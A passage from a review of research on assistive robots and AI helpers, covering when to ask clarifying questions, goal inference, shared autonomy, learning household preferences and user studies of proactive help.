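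*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) instead assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake: 1 for asking about a clear instruction, 4 for refusing a clear instruction, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous instruction without asking, and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or ambiguous, the helper should act when the probability that it is clear is above 5/6, and otherwise ask.

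Derner tested this rule with three small current models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4, each with and without a short reasoning step. These are the average results on 441 household instructions, about 20% of which were ambiguous:

| Method | Average cost | Instructions it asked about | Clear instructions it carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly whether to act, ask or refuse | 0.83 | 23% | 92% |
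| CATWAY | 0.28 | 29% | 72% |

CATWAY made fewer serious mistakes, but it failed to act on more than a quarter of the clear instructions. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the penalties for each kind of error, which Derner chose to reflect priorities and did not measure. If the penalty for a needless question were 2 instead of 1, the helper would act on a probability above 5/7.

The rule also needs reliable probabilities, which are hard to get from these models. Derner asked each model to classify the same instruction ten times. All ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions used for fitting, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first, so counting the answers gave little indication of how doubtful a case was. In two of the six set-ups, a helper that relied on this count never carried out a clear instruction. CATWAY avoids this by also asking the model to rate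 how ambiguous, infeasible and risky each instruction is. It then uses 432 labelled household instructions to learn how much to rely on each signal.

Derner left out instructions where the only choice was between interchangeable pieces of tableware, because a sensible assistant would just pick one. That is reasonable for two identical water glasses, but whether a wine glass and a water glass are interchangeable depends on the person, and so does whether the helper should ask. Researchers who sort instructions into clear and ambiguous ones before a test make that judgment for the helper.

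### Scoring a question

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, combine correct help and the number of questions into one score, which they call clarification utility:

$$U=\frac{\text{number of steps with correct help}}{\text{number of steps}+\text{number of questions}}$$

Here a step is an hour of the day in which the helper has to choose how to assist. A helper that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.6, the same as one that is right 90% of the time and asks a question in half the steps.

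In simulated homes with ten simulated people, helpers that could ask questions were more accurate and had higher clarification utility than those that always relied on inference. Some of this benefit probably comes from learning people's habits over several days, not just from resolving the current task.

The score sets quite a high bar for each question, because one more question raises $U$ only if it adds more correct help than the current value of $U$. Suppose a helper with a score of 0.6 has an even chance of bringing the right glasses. Asking would raise that chance from 0.5 to 1. The gain of 0.5 is less than 0.6, so the question would lower the helper's score unless the answer also helped later. The score is the same whether a wrong glass adds 4 steps or 14 to the person's work, whereas the expected benefit of asking would rise with the number of steps added.

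### An easy question at a good moment

The most informative question can be hard to answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) considers both how informative a question is and how easy it is to answer when a person says something like "bring me a drink". A robot setting the table might rule out half the glasses in the cupboard by asking whether the person wants ones that hold more than 300 ml, but few people would know the answer, and it would be easier for them to say whether they want wine glasses.

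The helper can also propose its best guess. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that uses the person's recent activity to interpret a vague request. It then offers a specific task, such as bringing a cup, and can explain why it suggested that task. A helper that assigns a probability of 0.8 to the person wanting wine glasses could ask, "Shall I bring the wine glasses?", and four times out of five the person would only have to say yes.

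Tests with simulated people make asking look easier than it is. In the cup-fetching tests, the person always knew which cup they wanted and answered at once. In Derner's test of what happens after a question, the replies were scripted. These tests can't show what happens when someone hasn't decided, doesn't hear the question, or is tired of answering.

Real people also disagree about when a robot should ask. In *EgoAsk* (2026), a system asked participants about objects either while they were tidying or afterwards. One participant enjoyed chatting while working, but another had moved on to other objects before the system finished asking about the first. Some preferred to answer after they had finished, and one wanted to be able to pause the questions when busy. Asking afterwards may work for learning where things belong, but a helper has to ask which glasses to bring before the person has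 fetched them.

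## Experiments with the people being helped

The small trials of NOPA, MindZero and GOMA suggest that people do better with a helper that understands their goal. Other experiments compare how much work a helper saves with how people feel about the help. People often like help that saves them work, but it can still annoy them if it comes at the wrong moment or takes away too much control.

### Fewer actions for the person

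Fern and colleagues tested their hidden-goal model by asking 12 computer science graduate students to play two computer games in a single session. In the first, players crossed a grid to collect an item such as wood, food or gold, opening a door each time they moved to a new square. The helper wasn't told which item they wanted, but it could open a door after each of their actions. It saved players 51% to 55% of their actions, depending on how it estimated the value of opening each door. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and a helper that was told the goal would have saved 78%.

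The second experiment used a cooking game with eight recipes. Players fetched ingredients from two shelves, poured them into a bowl, then mixed and heated them. The helper could do almost everything except pour, because pouring can't be undone. One version of the helper waited until the recipe was fairly certain before helping, and saved players 54% of their actions. Another version helped sooner and saved 64%.

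Fern and colleagues measured these savings against the calculated minimum number of actions a player would have needed alone. Real players make mistakes, so the true savings were probably larger. In a survey, players said they liked the door-opening helper's tolerance of roundabout routes, but Fern and colleagues report no ratings of how helpful it felt. The bolder cook may therefore have saved more work but irritated players more.

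### Noticing half a second

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured both speed and opinion. They analysed results from 196 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant moved a cartoon figure around a screen and worked with a cartoon robot to complete five or six tasks as quickly as possible. Some tasks needed only one of them, and others needed both at once. Everyone did 45 rounds, 15 with each of three robots:

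- The fixed robot planned at the start and changed its plan only when it had to.
- The reactive robot made a new plan whenever the participant reached a task.
- The predictive robot made a new plan while the participant was still on the way. For half the participants it knew where they were going, and for the other half it inferred this from their movement, using the noisily rational model.

Participants rated each robot on a seven-point scale for fluency, contribution, trust, capability and perceptiveness.

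| Robot | Time per round, compared with the reactive robot | Average rating, compared with the reactive robot | How often both went for the same one-person task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.52 seconds slower | 0.72 lower | 18.1% |
| Reactive | – | – | 14.6% |
| Predictive, inferring the destination | 0.47 seconds faster | 0.91 higher | 8.6% |
| Predictive, knowing the destination | 0.69 seconds faster | 1.44 higher | 1.5% |

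Half a second seems too little to explain such a difference in ratings. Participants may instead have noticed how often the robot went for a task they had already chosen. At the table, the equivalent would be the robot and the person reaching for the same glass.

The inferring robot was wrong about the destination 27% of the time, but people still preferred it to the reactive one. It kept watching and could correct itself within moments. A wrong guess wasted only a little time, since nothing on the screen could break. The robot also knew every task that had to be done, so it only had to guess what the person would do next. A table-setting helper in the same position would already know that the person wanted three wine glasses.

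### Faster help that people may not prefer

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, found a less consistent link between speed and preference. They compared two ways for a robot to help before it knows the goal. In the usual method, the robot waits until it can predict the goal with some confidence, then helps with that goal. In their method, the robot helps from the start by choosing movements that are useful for several likely goals, which is like bringing the plates first.

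| Task | People | Fastest | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a robot arm to pick up objects | 10 | Early help | A lean towards waiting, not statistically significant |
| Steering a fork to a bite of food | 23 | A fully autonomous robot, then early help | Early help over waiting |
| Wrapping gifts beside a robot | 28 | A fixed order and waiting | No clear difference between methods |

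In the first task, participants used joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass. With early help, they finished sooner and moved the joysticks less, and they noticed it was quicker. But they felt less in control, and one disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Some who preferred early help let the arm do most of the moving and only corrected its course. Those who preferred the arm to wait often pushed against its movements. All ten had experience with robotics, so they may not represent the people who would use such an arm at home.

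Participants preferred early help in the feeding task, which was harder. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so they had to keep switching modes. They also had to turn the fork to point downwards before they could line it up with the food. The waiting method gave no help for the first 29 seconds on average, and by then people had usually finished that part. With early help, the whole task took an average of 18.5 seconds, and 8 of 22 people never needed to switch modes.

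People in the feeding task felt less in control with each increase in the robot's help, from steering it without help to full autonomy. Yet they preferred a robot that helped early to one that waited, so they seem willing to give up some control over a tedious job. Full autonomy was fastest, but participants tended to rank it below steering without help. This ranking is hard to interpret because the autonomous robot chose the food itself, and one person complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted. That person might have been happier if the robot had brought the marshmallow, but another participant said that full autonomy "made me feel inadequate".

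In the third task, a robot stamped four boxes while the person tied ribbons around them. Early help was slowest, at 66 seconds compared with 59 for a robot that followed a fixed order and 61 for one that waited. But it was the only method without collisions, which Javdani and colleagues defined as the robot's hand coming within 8 cm of the person's. Collisions occurred in 12 of 26 trials with the fixed order and 8 of 26 with waiting. People rated the fixed order 5.6 out of 7 on average when there was no collision and 4.4 when there was one. They apparently minded the robot's hand coming too close more than losing a few seconds.

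### Building a house from an unseen design

The helpers above chose among a handful of goals. In *AssistanceZero*, the helper worked with people building houses in Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks. The helper couldn't see the design, which was one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

A neural network uses what has happened so far to estimate which type of block belongs at each location, instead of listing designs. These estimates are enough to calculate the expected value of an action because the reward for each block depends only on its own location. A correct change earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. If there is a 0.7 probability that a block should be removed, breaking it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. A table-setting version could estimate which glass belongs at each place. After the person set out one wine glass, it would raise the probability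 of wine glasses at the other places.

The helper then uses these estimates to plan:

1. It simulates an action that the network rates as promising.
2. It draws a likely response from the network's predictions of what the person will do.
3. It scores both actions using the estimated design, which it updates to reflect the person's simulated response.
4. It repeats this to look further ahead, and uses the results of many such simulations to choose its real action.

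A standard reinforcement learning method did much worse because it had to learn to guess the design while also learning to act on its guesses. Its early changes were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

The helper trained with a simulated person. The researchers based this person on recordings of five people building houses, and added some planning so that it built at about the same speed as those five. They also tried simulated people that only maximised their score, including one close to the noisily rational model. These built much faster than real people and predicted real people's actions poorly, and the helpers trained with them did worst. This is evidence against relying on the noisily rational model alone for long, complicated tasks.

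The researchers also trained two helpers by imitation. One predicted what the person would do next and did it for them, much as autocomplete finishes a line of code. The other started from the first and then learned to copy an expert human helper. Over 1,000 simulated houses for each helper, the results were:

| Helper | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the helper |
|---|---|---|
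| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The expert's recordings covered only nine building sessions, so imitation might do better with more examples.

Sixteen people then built a house five times each, first for practice and then under four conditions in varying order. They rated helpfulness out of 5, giving 1.7 to the helper that copied an expert, 3.1 to AssistanceZero, and 4.0 to an experienced human player who also couldn't see the design. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed similar ones. In this study, the helper that saved more work also felt more helpful, though 3.1 is a middling score.

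### How far blocks stand in for housework

A helper building a house can dig the foundation while knowing little about the design, just as a helper setting a table can lay plates before knowing which glasses to bring. In both tasks, a correction to one item can also apply to similar items. If a helper lays three wine glasses and the person swaps one for a water glass, it should probably swap the other two.

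But mistakes are easier to undo in Minecraft than in a home. The players had unlimited blocks and could remove a wrong one in a single action, whereas a dropped wine glass stays broken. The score also treats all blocks alike and doesn't depend on who places them, so it can't reflect that someone enjoys setting out the glasses themselves.

The players could also see the finished design on the screen, so they always knew what they wanted and had no reason to change their minds. The study is therefore good evidence that a helper can be useful when there are too many goals to list, but weaker evidence that people would welcome such a helper in their kitchen.

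### Asking for help or being offered it

In those experiments, the helper joined in without being asked. San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, studied what happens when people have to ask. Twenty participants built a 32-piece puzzle while a robot arm fetched pieces on command. The researchers hid one piece in a box and removed the colour from the instructions so that participants would get stuck. They could then call a human helper in another room.

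Participants took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask for help after realising they needed it, and two never asked. Two participants failed to finish, and another two finished without the missing piece. In interviews afterwards, 13 said they had feared bothering the helper, and 7 said they had feared being judged.

Even so, 14 of the 20 participants preferred asking a human for help to receiving it unprompted. They were more open to a robot that took the initiative. Eleven liked that idea, and 11 liked the idea of asking a robot for help. Some expected a robot not to judge them, and some said they would ask it sooner and more often.

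San Martin and colleagues conclude that users prefer proactive robot help. The evidence for this is weak, because 11 out of 20 is a slim majority and no participant tried such help; the robot only fetched the pieces they requested. People may also be more accepting of an imagined robot that helps at the right moment than of a real one that keeps handing them the wrong piece.

### When people resent unrequested help

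The person's skill seems to matter, as some of San Martin and colleagues' participants thought an expert would want the robot to wait longer before stepping in. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reviews psychological research that may explain why. Unrequested help can imply that the helper doubts the person's competence, and the threat is greater when the helper has higher status or the task is part of how the person sees themselves. If a helper lays out the glasses, a keen host may therefore mind more than someone who sees the task as a chore. However, if people do see robots as less judgmental than humans, the threat may be smaller with robots than research on human helpers suggests.

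Nine participants in the puzzle study worried that a robot would help too soon, while people in the feeding task wanted help sooner. This may be because turning a fork with a joystick is tedious, whereas someone may want to solve a puzzle without help. Seven of the puzzle participants said they would rather have hints than complete help, and five of those seven wanted the robot to point to the piece instead of bringing it. A helper setting the table could similarly lay the plates at once but point out where the wine glasses are.

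Help that comes too early can also make people feel less in control. *Control Without Control* describes a feeding robot that inferred from people's behaviour when they were ready for a bite. It sometimes offered one too soon, and some users felt they had to stay "unnaturally still". A few preferred a simpler version that waited for them to open their mouths.

A robot can act independently without making its user feel powerless. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang and colleagues asked people to rate four levels of robot autonomy and rank them for various household tasks. People generally felt less in control when the robot acted autonomously or when a third party programmed or operated it. However, they kept a strong sense of control over an autonomous robot that they had programmed themselves. Someone might be comfortable with a helper that lays out wine glasses every Friday if they set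 that rule themselves. When the stakes were high, as in preparing a snack for a child with allergies, people more strongly preferred robots that left them in control.

People may also be more likely to blame the algorithm when it has full control. In the feeding task, 8 people failed to get a bite during a fully autonomous trial, and 5 of them commented on the algorithm's failure. Of the 19 who failed while steering without help, only 2 commented on their own performance. Most blamed something else, such as the joystick or their view of the plate. With shared control, people did not blame the algorithm for its mistakes.

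### From one session to several weeks

Except for Liu and colleagues' online experiment, the trials that measured performance had between 10 and 28 participants. A study that small can easily miss a moderate difference in preference. Each person also typically used the helper for a single session, which is too short to show whether irritation fades or grows. One participant in Javdani and colleagues' first task came to slightly prefer early help after learning how it behaved, and thought more experience might strengthen that preference. But someone who likes a helper at first might also tire of it over several months.

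Longer tests matter more as helpers take more initiative. Patel and Chernova define three levels of assistance by how much the robot has to work out for itself. At level 0 it only reacts, while at level 2, unprompted assistance, it may also prepare for tasks the person hasn't started. Liu and colleagues' robot was at level 1, because it knew the goal but not how the person would pursue it. The Minecraft helper was closer to level 2, but it worked on only one house at a time. A full level 2 helper might put out a cereal bowl before anyone came down to breakfast, but it would first need to learn the household's routines.

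Patel and Chernova tested level 2 helpers in three simulated households over several weeks. Researchers had previously scored such methods on how well they predicted recorded behaviour. On that test, two earlier methods scored 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1. When the robot's actions could change the home and a language model generated the person's responses, the scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002. One misplaced object could put the robot in an unfamiliar situation, where it made more mistakes.

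The paper's method, GAP, learns which goals the person pursues, when they usually start each one, the order in which they usually do the steps, and which kinds of help they accept. It briefly stops offering help the person has just rejected. GAP saved the person a net 17.7 actions for every 100 they would have taken alone, while a robot that knew the person's upcoming actions saved 44.4. With a simpler simulated person, who kept to a routine and moved misplaced objects only when needed, GAP saved 30.8.

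The 17.7 leaves out another 11.7 actions per 100 in which the person had to collect something the robot had put in the wrong place. If looking for each of these objects took as much effort as 1.5 ordinary actions, the saving would disappear. Patel and Chernova also assume that every ordinary action takes the same effort, so their results can't show whether someone would rather have done a job alone. They call for studies with real users to check whether people respond to help as the language model does.

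## Studies of preferences that differ between people

Suppose that 80% of households always use wine glasses at dinner and the other 20% always use water glasses. If bringing the right glass saves 6 steps and bringing the wrong one adds 4, as before, a helper that always brings wine glasses saves an average of 4 steps per glass, but it creates extra work every night for one household in five. A helper that knew each household's preference would save 6 steps per glass in all of them.

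The same 80% would also arise if every household used wine glasses on four evenings in five, with no pattern. The majority guess would then be the best one for every household, and learning about a particular household wouldn't improve it. So a designer can't judge from the average alone whether personalisation is worthwhile. That depends on how much households differ from each other and how much each one varies from evening to evening.

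### What three dinners can teach

Suppose a helper arrives in a new home and treats every possible rate of using wine glasses, from never to always, as equally likely. If it then sees $n$ dinners, $k$ of them with wine glasses, Bayes' rule gives this probability of wine glasses at the next dinner:

$$P(\text{wine next})=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which works as if the helper had already seen one dinner of each kind. The helper's belief starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3, then 3/4, then 4/5 over three dinners with wine glasses. The first dinner is enough to change the helper's best choice from bringing one glass of each kind, which is worth 2 steps at 1/2, to bringing only a wine glass, which is worth about 2.7 steps at 2/3.

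A helper that knows about other households can start from their average instead. If 80% of dinners elsewhere involve wine glasses, and the helper gives that fact the same weight as $m$ dinners in this home, the formula becomes $(k+0.8m)/(n+m)$. Suppose the first dinner here is with water glasses. If households are much alike, $m$ might be 10, so the estimated probability of wine glasses falls only to 0.73, and the helper should bring a wine glass the next evening. If each household has its own consistent habit, $m$ might be 0.5, so the probability falls to 0.27, and the helper should bring a water glass.

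The rule treats all dinners as alike, which is a problem if guests came to all three. The rule will also mislead a helper that applies it to a weekday lunch. If the household uses wine glasses at one lunch in twenty, a helper with a belief of 4/5 expects to save 4 steps by fetching one but adds 3.5 on average. The helper could keep a separate count for each kind of meal, but separating three meals a day by day of the week and by whether guests are present would require 42 counts, and most would include very few meals for months. Asking "Do you only use these when people come round?" could spare the helper a lot of watching.

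### How people tidy

Researchers have studied differences in taste mostly through tidying, where it is easy to record who puts what where. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, in *Robot, Organize my Shelves!* (2015), surveyed over 1,200 people about which groceries they would keep on the same shelf. Each person answered yes, maybe or no for about 30 pairs of items. The method then predicted the answers they hadn't given, much as a shopping site recommends products:

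$$\text{rating}=\mu+b_{\text{pair}}+b_{\text{person}}+s_{\text{pair}}\cdot t_{\text{person}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating. The two $b$ terms account for pairs that most people keep together, such as salt and pepper, and people who tend to group everything. The last term captures individual taste by matching a short list of numbers for the pair with a similar list for the person. For example, people who kept coffee with honey also tended to keep tea with sugar.

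Abdo and colleagues scored the predictions with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false matches and missed ones. Giving everyone the average answer scored 0.45. The personal predictions scored 0.60 after 8 well-chosen questions and 0.63 after 20. Reaching 0.60 took at least 12 questions when they were chosen at random. The useful questions tended to be about pairs that people disagree about. A helper learning to set tables should likewise ask about glasses before plates, because people differ more about where glasses go.

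In a smaller test, 15 people sorted 26 toys into boxes. With data on 300 of the 325 pairs of toys, the method reproduced a person's whole arrangement 80% of the time, compared with 56% to 58% for the average. With data on 100 pairs, it did so 55% of the time. A real robot then put groceries back on the correct shelf 82% of the time when it could see where the person kept the other 15 items.

Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, studied exactly where people place objects, including on a dining table. They collected arrangements from 75 people and trained a neural network on 67 of them. For each of the other eight, the network estimated the person's taste from one arrangement and produced its own version of the table. When the researchers plotted these estimates, those for left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters.

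The eight people rated the results for tidiness out of 10. Putting each object in its average position scored 2.34, and the personalised table scored 9.12. This comparison exaggerates the value of personalisation, because the average of several tidy tables isn't tidy. If half the people put the fork to the left of the plate and half to the right, the fork's average position is on the plate. A fairer comparison is with a method that learned common arrangements without adapting to the individual, which scored 6.98.

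Kapelyukh and Johns also hid one object at a time and measured how far each prediction was from where the person had put it.

| Object | Error using the average position | Error using the person's taste |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | 15.1 cm | 1.2 cm |
| Knife | 13.5 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Cup | 11.4 cm | 5.7 cm |
| Plate | 1.6 cm | 2.0 cm |

For the plate, the average was at least as good. Personalisation is only worth the effort for things people disagree about.

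### Turning examples into rules

Both of those methods need data from many other people. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) replaces that data with a language model's general knowledge. The person gives two examples for each storage place, such as a yellow shirt and white socks for the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt for the closet. The model summarises these examples as a rule, such as light clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, and then applies it to new objects.

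Wu and colleagues tested this on 96 written scenarios with 4 to 10 examples each, using a version of GPT-3.

| What the language model had | New objects put in the right place |
|---|---|
| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The person's examples | 78.5% |
| The examples and its own summary of them | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a human | 97.5% |

Placing objects by common sense scored low because the places, though sensible, weren't the ones this person preferred. On a real robot, the system put away 85% of 240 objects correctly. The language model chose the right place for every object the robot's overhead camera found, so the failures came from seeing and handling objects.

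These results may overstate how much a robot can learn from a few examples, because a short rule could describe the preferences in the scenarios. Forty people also compared the placements, and preferred TidyBot's 46.9% of the time and the best competing method's 19.1%, with the rest tied. They were judging how well the placements matched the preferences in the scenario, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would want their own things put there.

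A few examples can also fit more than one rule. Suppose someone keeps wine glasses and champagne flutes in the cabinet, and tumblers and mugs on the shelf. The rule might be that glasses with stems go in the cabinet, or that glasses for alcohol do. The helper can't tell from these examples where to put a beer glass, which is for alcohol but usually has no stem.

### Learning what help someone wants

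A helper can know where a person keeps glasses without knowing which jobs to take over. PARAssist, Aliasghari and Nejat's system for interpreting vague requests, learns which jobs to take over by comparing what a person does alone with what they ask the robot to do.

1. It watches the person through a camera, and a vision-language model rates each task they do on 15 demands, such as heavy lifting, reaching overhead, bending down and remembering things.
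2. It rates the tasks they ask the robot to do in the same way.
3. From the past seven days of both, it learns to estimate how likely the person is to want help with a task that has given demands.
4. When a vague request comes, it lists up to ten possible tasks. It multiplies each one's relevance to what the person is doing by the estimated probability that they would want help with it, and suggests the highest scorers.

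Suppose someone always lays the table alone but asks the robot to get things down from high shelves. When they say "help me with dinner", laying forks might score 0.9 for relevance and 0.2 for preference, for a product of 0.18. Getting wine glasses off the top shelf might score 0.8 and 0.9, for a product of 0.72, so the robot would offer to get the glasses.

Aliasghari and Nejat tested the system on three invented histories, running each ten times. All three ended with the same video of a person at a washing machine saying "help me with the laundry". A trial counted as a success if at least one of the top two suggestions both matched the kind of help the person usually asked for and helped to start the wash.

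| Help the person had asked for before | Most common suggestion | Successes | Successes with less reasoning by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching high | Move a piece of clothing off the dryer | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Bending down | Pick up a sock from the floor | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Lifting heavy things | Fetch the detergent | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The learned preferences affected the suggestions. When the researchers removed the preference score, neither suggestion matched the person's pattern in 7 of 10 trials for reaching and 6 of 10 for lifting. But the system took about a minute to make suggestions, or just over 20 seconds with less reasoning, and by then someone might have started the machine. The test also made learning easy, because each history differed in a single obvious demand. In a second test, which used a physical robot at a reception desk, members of the research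 group played all the parts, so there is no evidence yet about how well the suggestions suit real users.

PARAssist also describes tasks only by how demanding they are. Laying forks and laying glasses are about equally demanding, so it couldn't learn that someone enjoys laying the glasses but would gladly hand over the forks.

### Asking only what could change a decision

Some facts are hard to learn by watching, such as whose mug this is and whether anyone else may use it. *EgoAsk* describes a system that asks a person wearing smart glasses about such facts while they handle the object. To decide what to ask, the system lists the household tasks in which the robot might use the object. For each piece of missing information, it then generates two possible answers and predicts how each would affect what the robot does. For example, if someone says they use a cup only for water, the robot should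 choose that cup when they ask for water and a different one when they ask for coffee. This matches the theory of expected benefit, in which a question has no value if every answer leads to the same action.

The system then drops questions it already has answers to and postpones any the person recently skipped. It scores each remaining question from 0 to 2 on both relevance to what the person is doing and usefulness to the robot, multiplies the two scores, and asks the question with the highest result. If every result is zero, it asks nothing. This scoring is cruder than an estimate of expected benefit because it doesn't include how likely each answer is or how much trouble a mistake would cause.

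Eighteen people tried three ways of teaching a robot about five objects at a time as they tidied a simulated home. In the first, they decided what to tell the robot. In the second, the robot asked questions during the tidying, and in the third, it asked them afterwards. The participants rated several burdens from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

| | Person decides what to say | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
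|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot doesn't know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

The robot's questions clearly spared people from working out what it needed to know. One participant hadn't thought of explaining what different cups were for until the robot asked. There is only tentative evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive, because the overall difference in interruption wasn't statistically significant. Total workload hardly changed, so the questions seem to have changed the kind of effort more than the amount.

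The study didn't test whether the robot learned correct information or gave better help later. The objects also belonged to the researchers, who asked participants to imagine owning them. People may find it easier or harder to answer questions when they have to invent a habit for a borrowed mug than when they can describe a real habit.

### Ranking movements

People may find it hard to describe how they want a robot arm to hand them a glass, but they can rank several attempts by how much they liked them. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CMA-ES-IG, a method that learns from such rankings. It describes each movement with a few numbers, assumes that a person's liking for the movement is a weighted sum of those numbers, and learns the weights.

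The method assumes people are noisily rational, so they rank movements less reliably when the movements are similarly valuable to them. If three handovers are worth 2, 1 and 0 to someone, the model predicts a 49% chance that they will rank them correctly. If the handovers are worth 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the chance falls to 19%, barely above the 17% expected from guessing.

This creates a dilemma. One earlier method shows people very different movements, which are easy to rank and informative, but it keeps showing mediocre ones even after it has learned a lot. Another searches near the movements the person has liked so far. Its suggestions improve, but they look so alike that people struggle to rank them. CMA-ES-IG combines the two:

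1. It generates many movements around its current best guess.
2. It sorts them into three groups of similar movements and shows the person the one at the centre of each group.
3. After the person ranks these three, it shifts the search towards the ones they preferred.

In simulations, the purely informative method learned people's weights more accurately when each movement had 4 or 8 features, and CMA-ES-IG was more accurate with 16 or 32. CMA-ES-IG showed people better movements at all four feature counts. In the simulated task of choosing a robot's voice, average accuracy was 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for the informative method, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This gap contradicts Dennler and colleagues' conclusion that CMA-ES-IG was at most 0.03 less accurate than the other methods on all four simulated robot tasks.

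Fourteen people then used all three methods to teach a robot arm to hand over a marker, cup or spoon, and a small tabletop robot to express emotions. They rated how well the robot adapted to them on a scale from 0 to 8, giving CMA-ES-IG 5.2, the method that searches nearby 4.7 and the informative method 4.5. They also ranked CMA-ES-IG highest overall. They found it significantly easier to use than the method that searches nearby, but not significantly easier than the informative method.

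This is good evidence that people like to see a robot improve as they teach it. It is weaker evidence that they ended up with a better handover, because the study didn't measure that independently or include a well-designed standard movement for comparison. Every handover also lasted nine seconds, so nobody could teach the arm to be quicker.

### Habits that are not preferences

A helper can predict someone's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they like. Suppose the wine glasses are on a shelf the person can't reach, so they use water glasses. After ten such dinners, the rule of succession gives a probability of 11/12 that they will use water glasses at the next one. That is a sensible prediction of what they will do alone, but someone who preferred wine glasses would have done the same, so the ten dinners are no evidence about their taste. If the helper puts both kinds within reach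 one evening and lets them choose, it will learn more about their taste from that choice than from the ten dinners.

A careless placement can also look like a preference. In the study by Kapelyukh and Johns, people sometimes preferred the network's version of their table to their own, rating it 9.12 on average compared with 8.60 for the one they had arranged. The network had corrected small errors by drawing on how similar people set their tables. But it might also move a fork that someone had put in an unusual place on purpose.

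PARAssist records every suggestion someone accepts as a task they wanted help with, so the helper may even have caused the habit. PARAssist's seven-day memory lets it drop old patterns, for example when someone recovers from an injury. But it will also lose a household's preferences for monthly visits from guests.

*EgoAsk* recommends that a robot ask whether an answer describes one occasion or a lasting habit, repeat what it has recorded, and let the person change or delete it. One participant complained of not knowing what the robot had remembered when it said "Okay, I've remembered it".

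### When housemates disagree

Some disagreements exist only because the helper has mixed people up. Suppose two housemates take turns setting the table for themselves over ten dinners, and one always uses wine glasses while the other always uses water glasses. A helper that keeps a single count for the household gives each type of glass a probability of 6/12, so it treats the choice as unpredictable. With a separate count for each person, it gives the right glass a probability of 6/7 for both. EgoAsk records whom each fact concerns. It can also record who owns a cup and whether others may use it, which would settle some disputes without weighing anyone's preferences.

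If they eat together, the helper can give each person the glass they like. They conflict only over something they have to share, such as whether all the glasses on the table should match. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) defines such conflicts by having each person mark each option as liked, disliked or neutral. One kind of conflict arises when somebody likes an option that somebody else dislikes. The method then weighs the arguments people give for their preferences. This seems better than counting votes, because "I can't grip a thin stem" is a stronger reason than "stems look nicer". But it could favour whoever argues best, and somebody still has to decide how much each argument counts.

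Li and colleagues' system for handling interruptions by other people takes a simpler approach. It follows the predicted preferences of the robot's user, so the other person's wishes count only as far as the user cares about them. That may be reasonable when the other person is a visitor, but when two housemates share a robot, both are its users.

The tidying studies offer little guidance for housemates whose tastes differ, because each study's method adapts to one person at a time. Like averaging the position of a fork, averaging the two housemates' tastes can also produce a result neither wants.

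Adding up the effort is more promising, but it can be unfair. Suppose the low cupboard has room for only one kind of glass, and getting a glass from the high shelf takes 4 extra steps. One housemate uses a wine glass six evenings a week, and the other uses a water glass on two. Keeping the wine glasses low adds 8 steps a week, and keeping the water glasses low adds 24. Keeping the wine glasses low therefore takes less effort overall, but the same person does all the extra work every week. Swapping the glasses each week would share the extra work, but the average would rise to 16 steps a week. A helper could instead keep the wine glasses low and do the fetching itself on the two evenings when someone wants a water glass.

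## Surveys and robots in real homes

In a laboratory or simulator, researchers choose the helper's job. In surveys, people say which jobs they would hand over, and a few robots now working in real homes show what happens when people hand jobs over.

### Which jobs people would hand over

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR-1K*, surveyed 1,461 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States to base the tasks in a robot simulator on what people need. Each questionnaire listed 50 activities and told people to "rate how much you want a robot to do this activity for you", from 1 to 10. The survey collected 50 ratings for each of 2,090 activities. Activities' average scores ranged from 1.9 to 9.3, with an overall mean of 5.16. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and recreation such as playing games scored lowest.

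In a pilot, ratings didn't differ significantly whether the question mentioned a robot, an assistant or automation, which suggests that people were rating the job more than the machine. However, the scale ran from "less beneficial" to "most beneficial", and finding help beneficial isn't quite the same as wanting it. Someone who enjoys laying out the glasses but could use the help has no obvious way to answer. The average scores can also hide disagreement.

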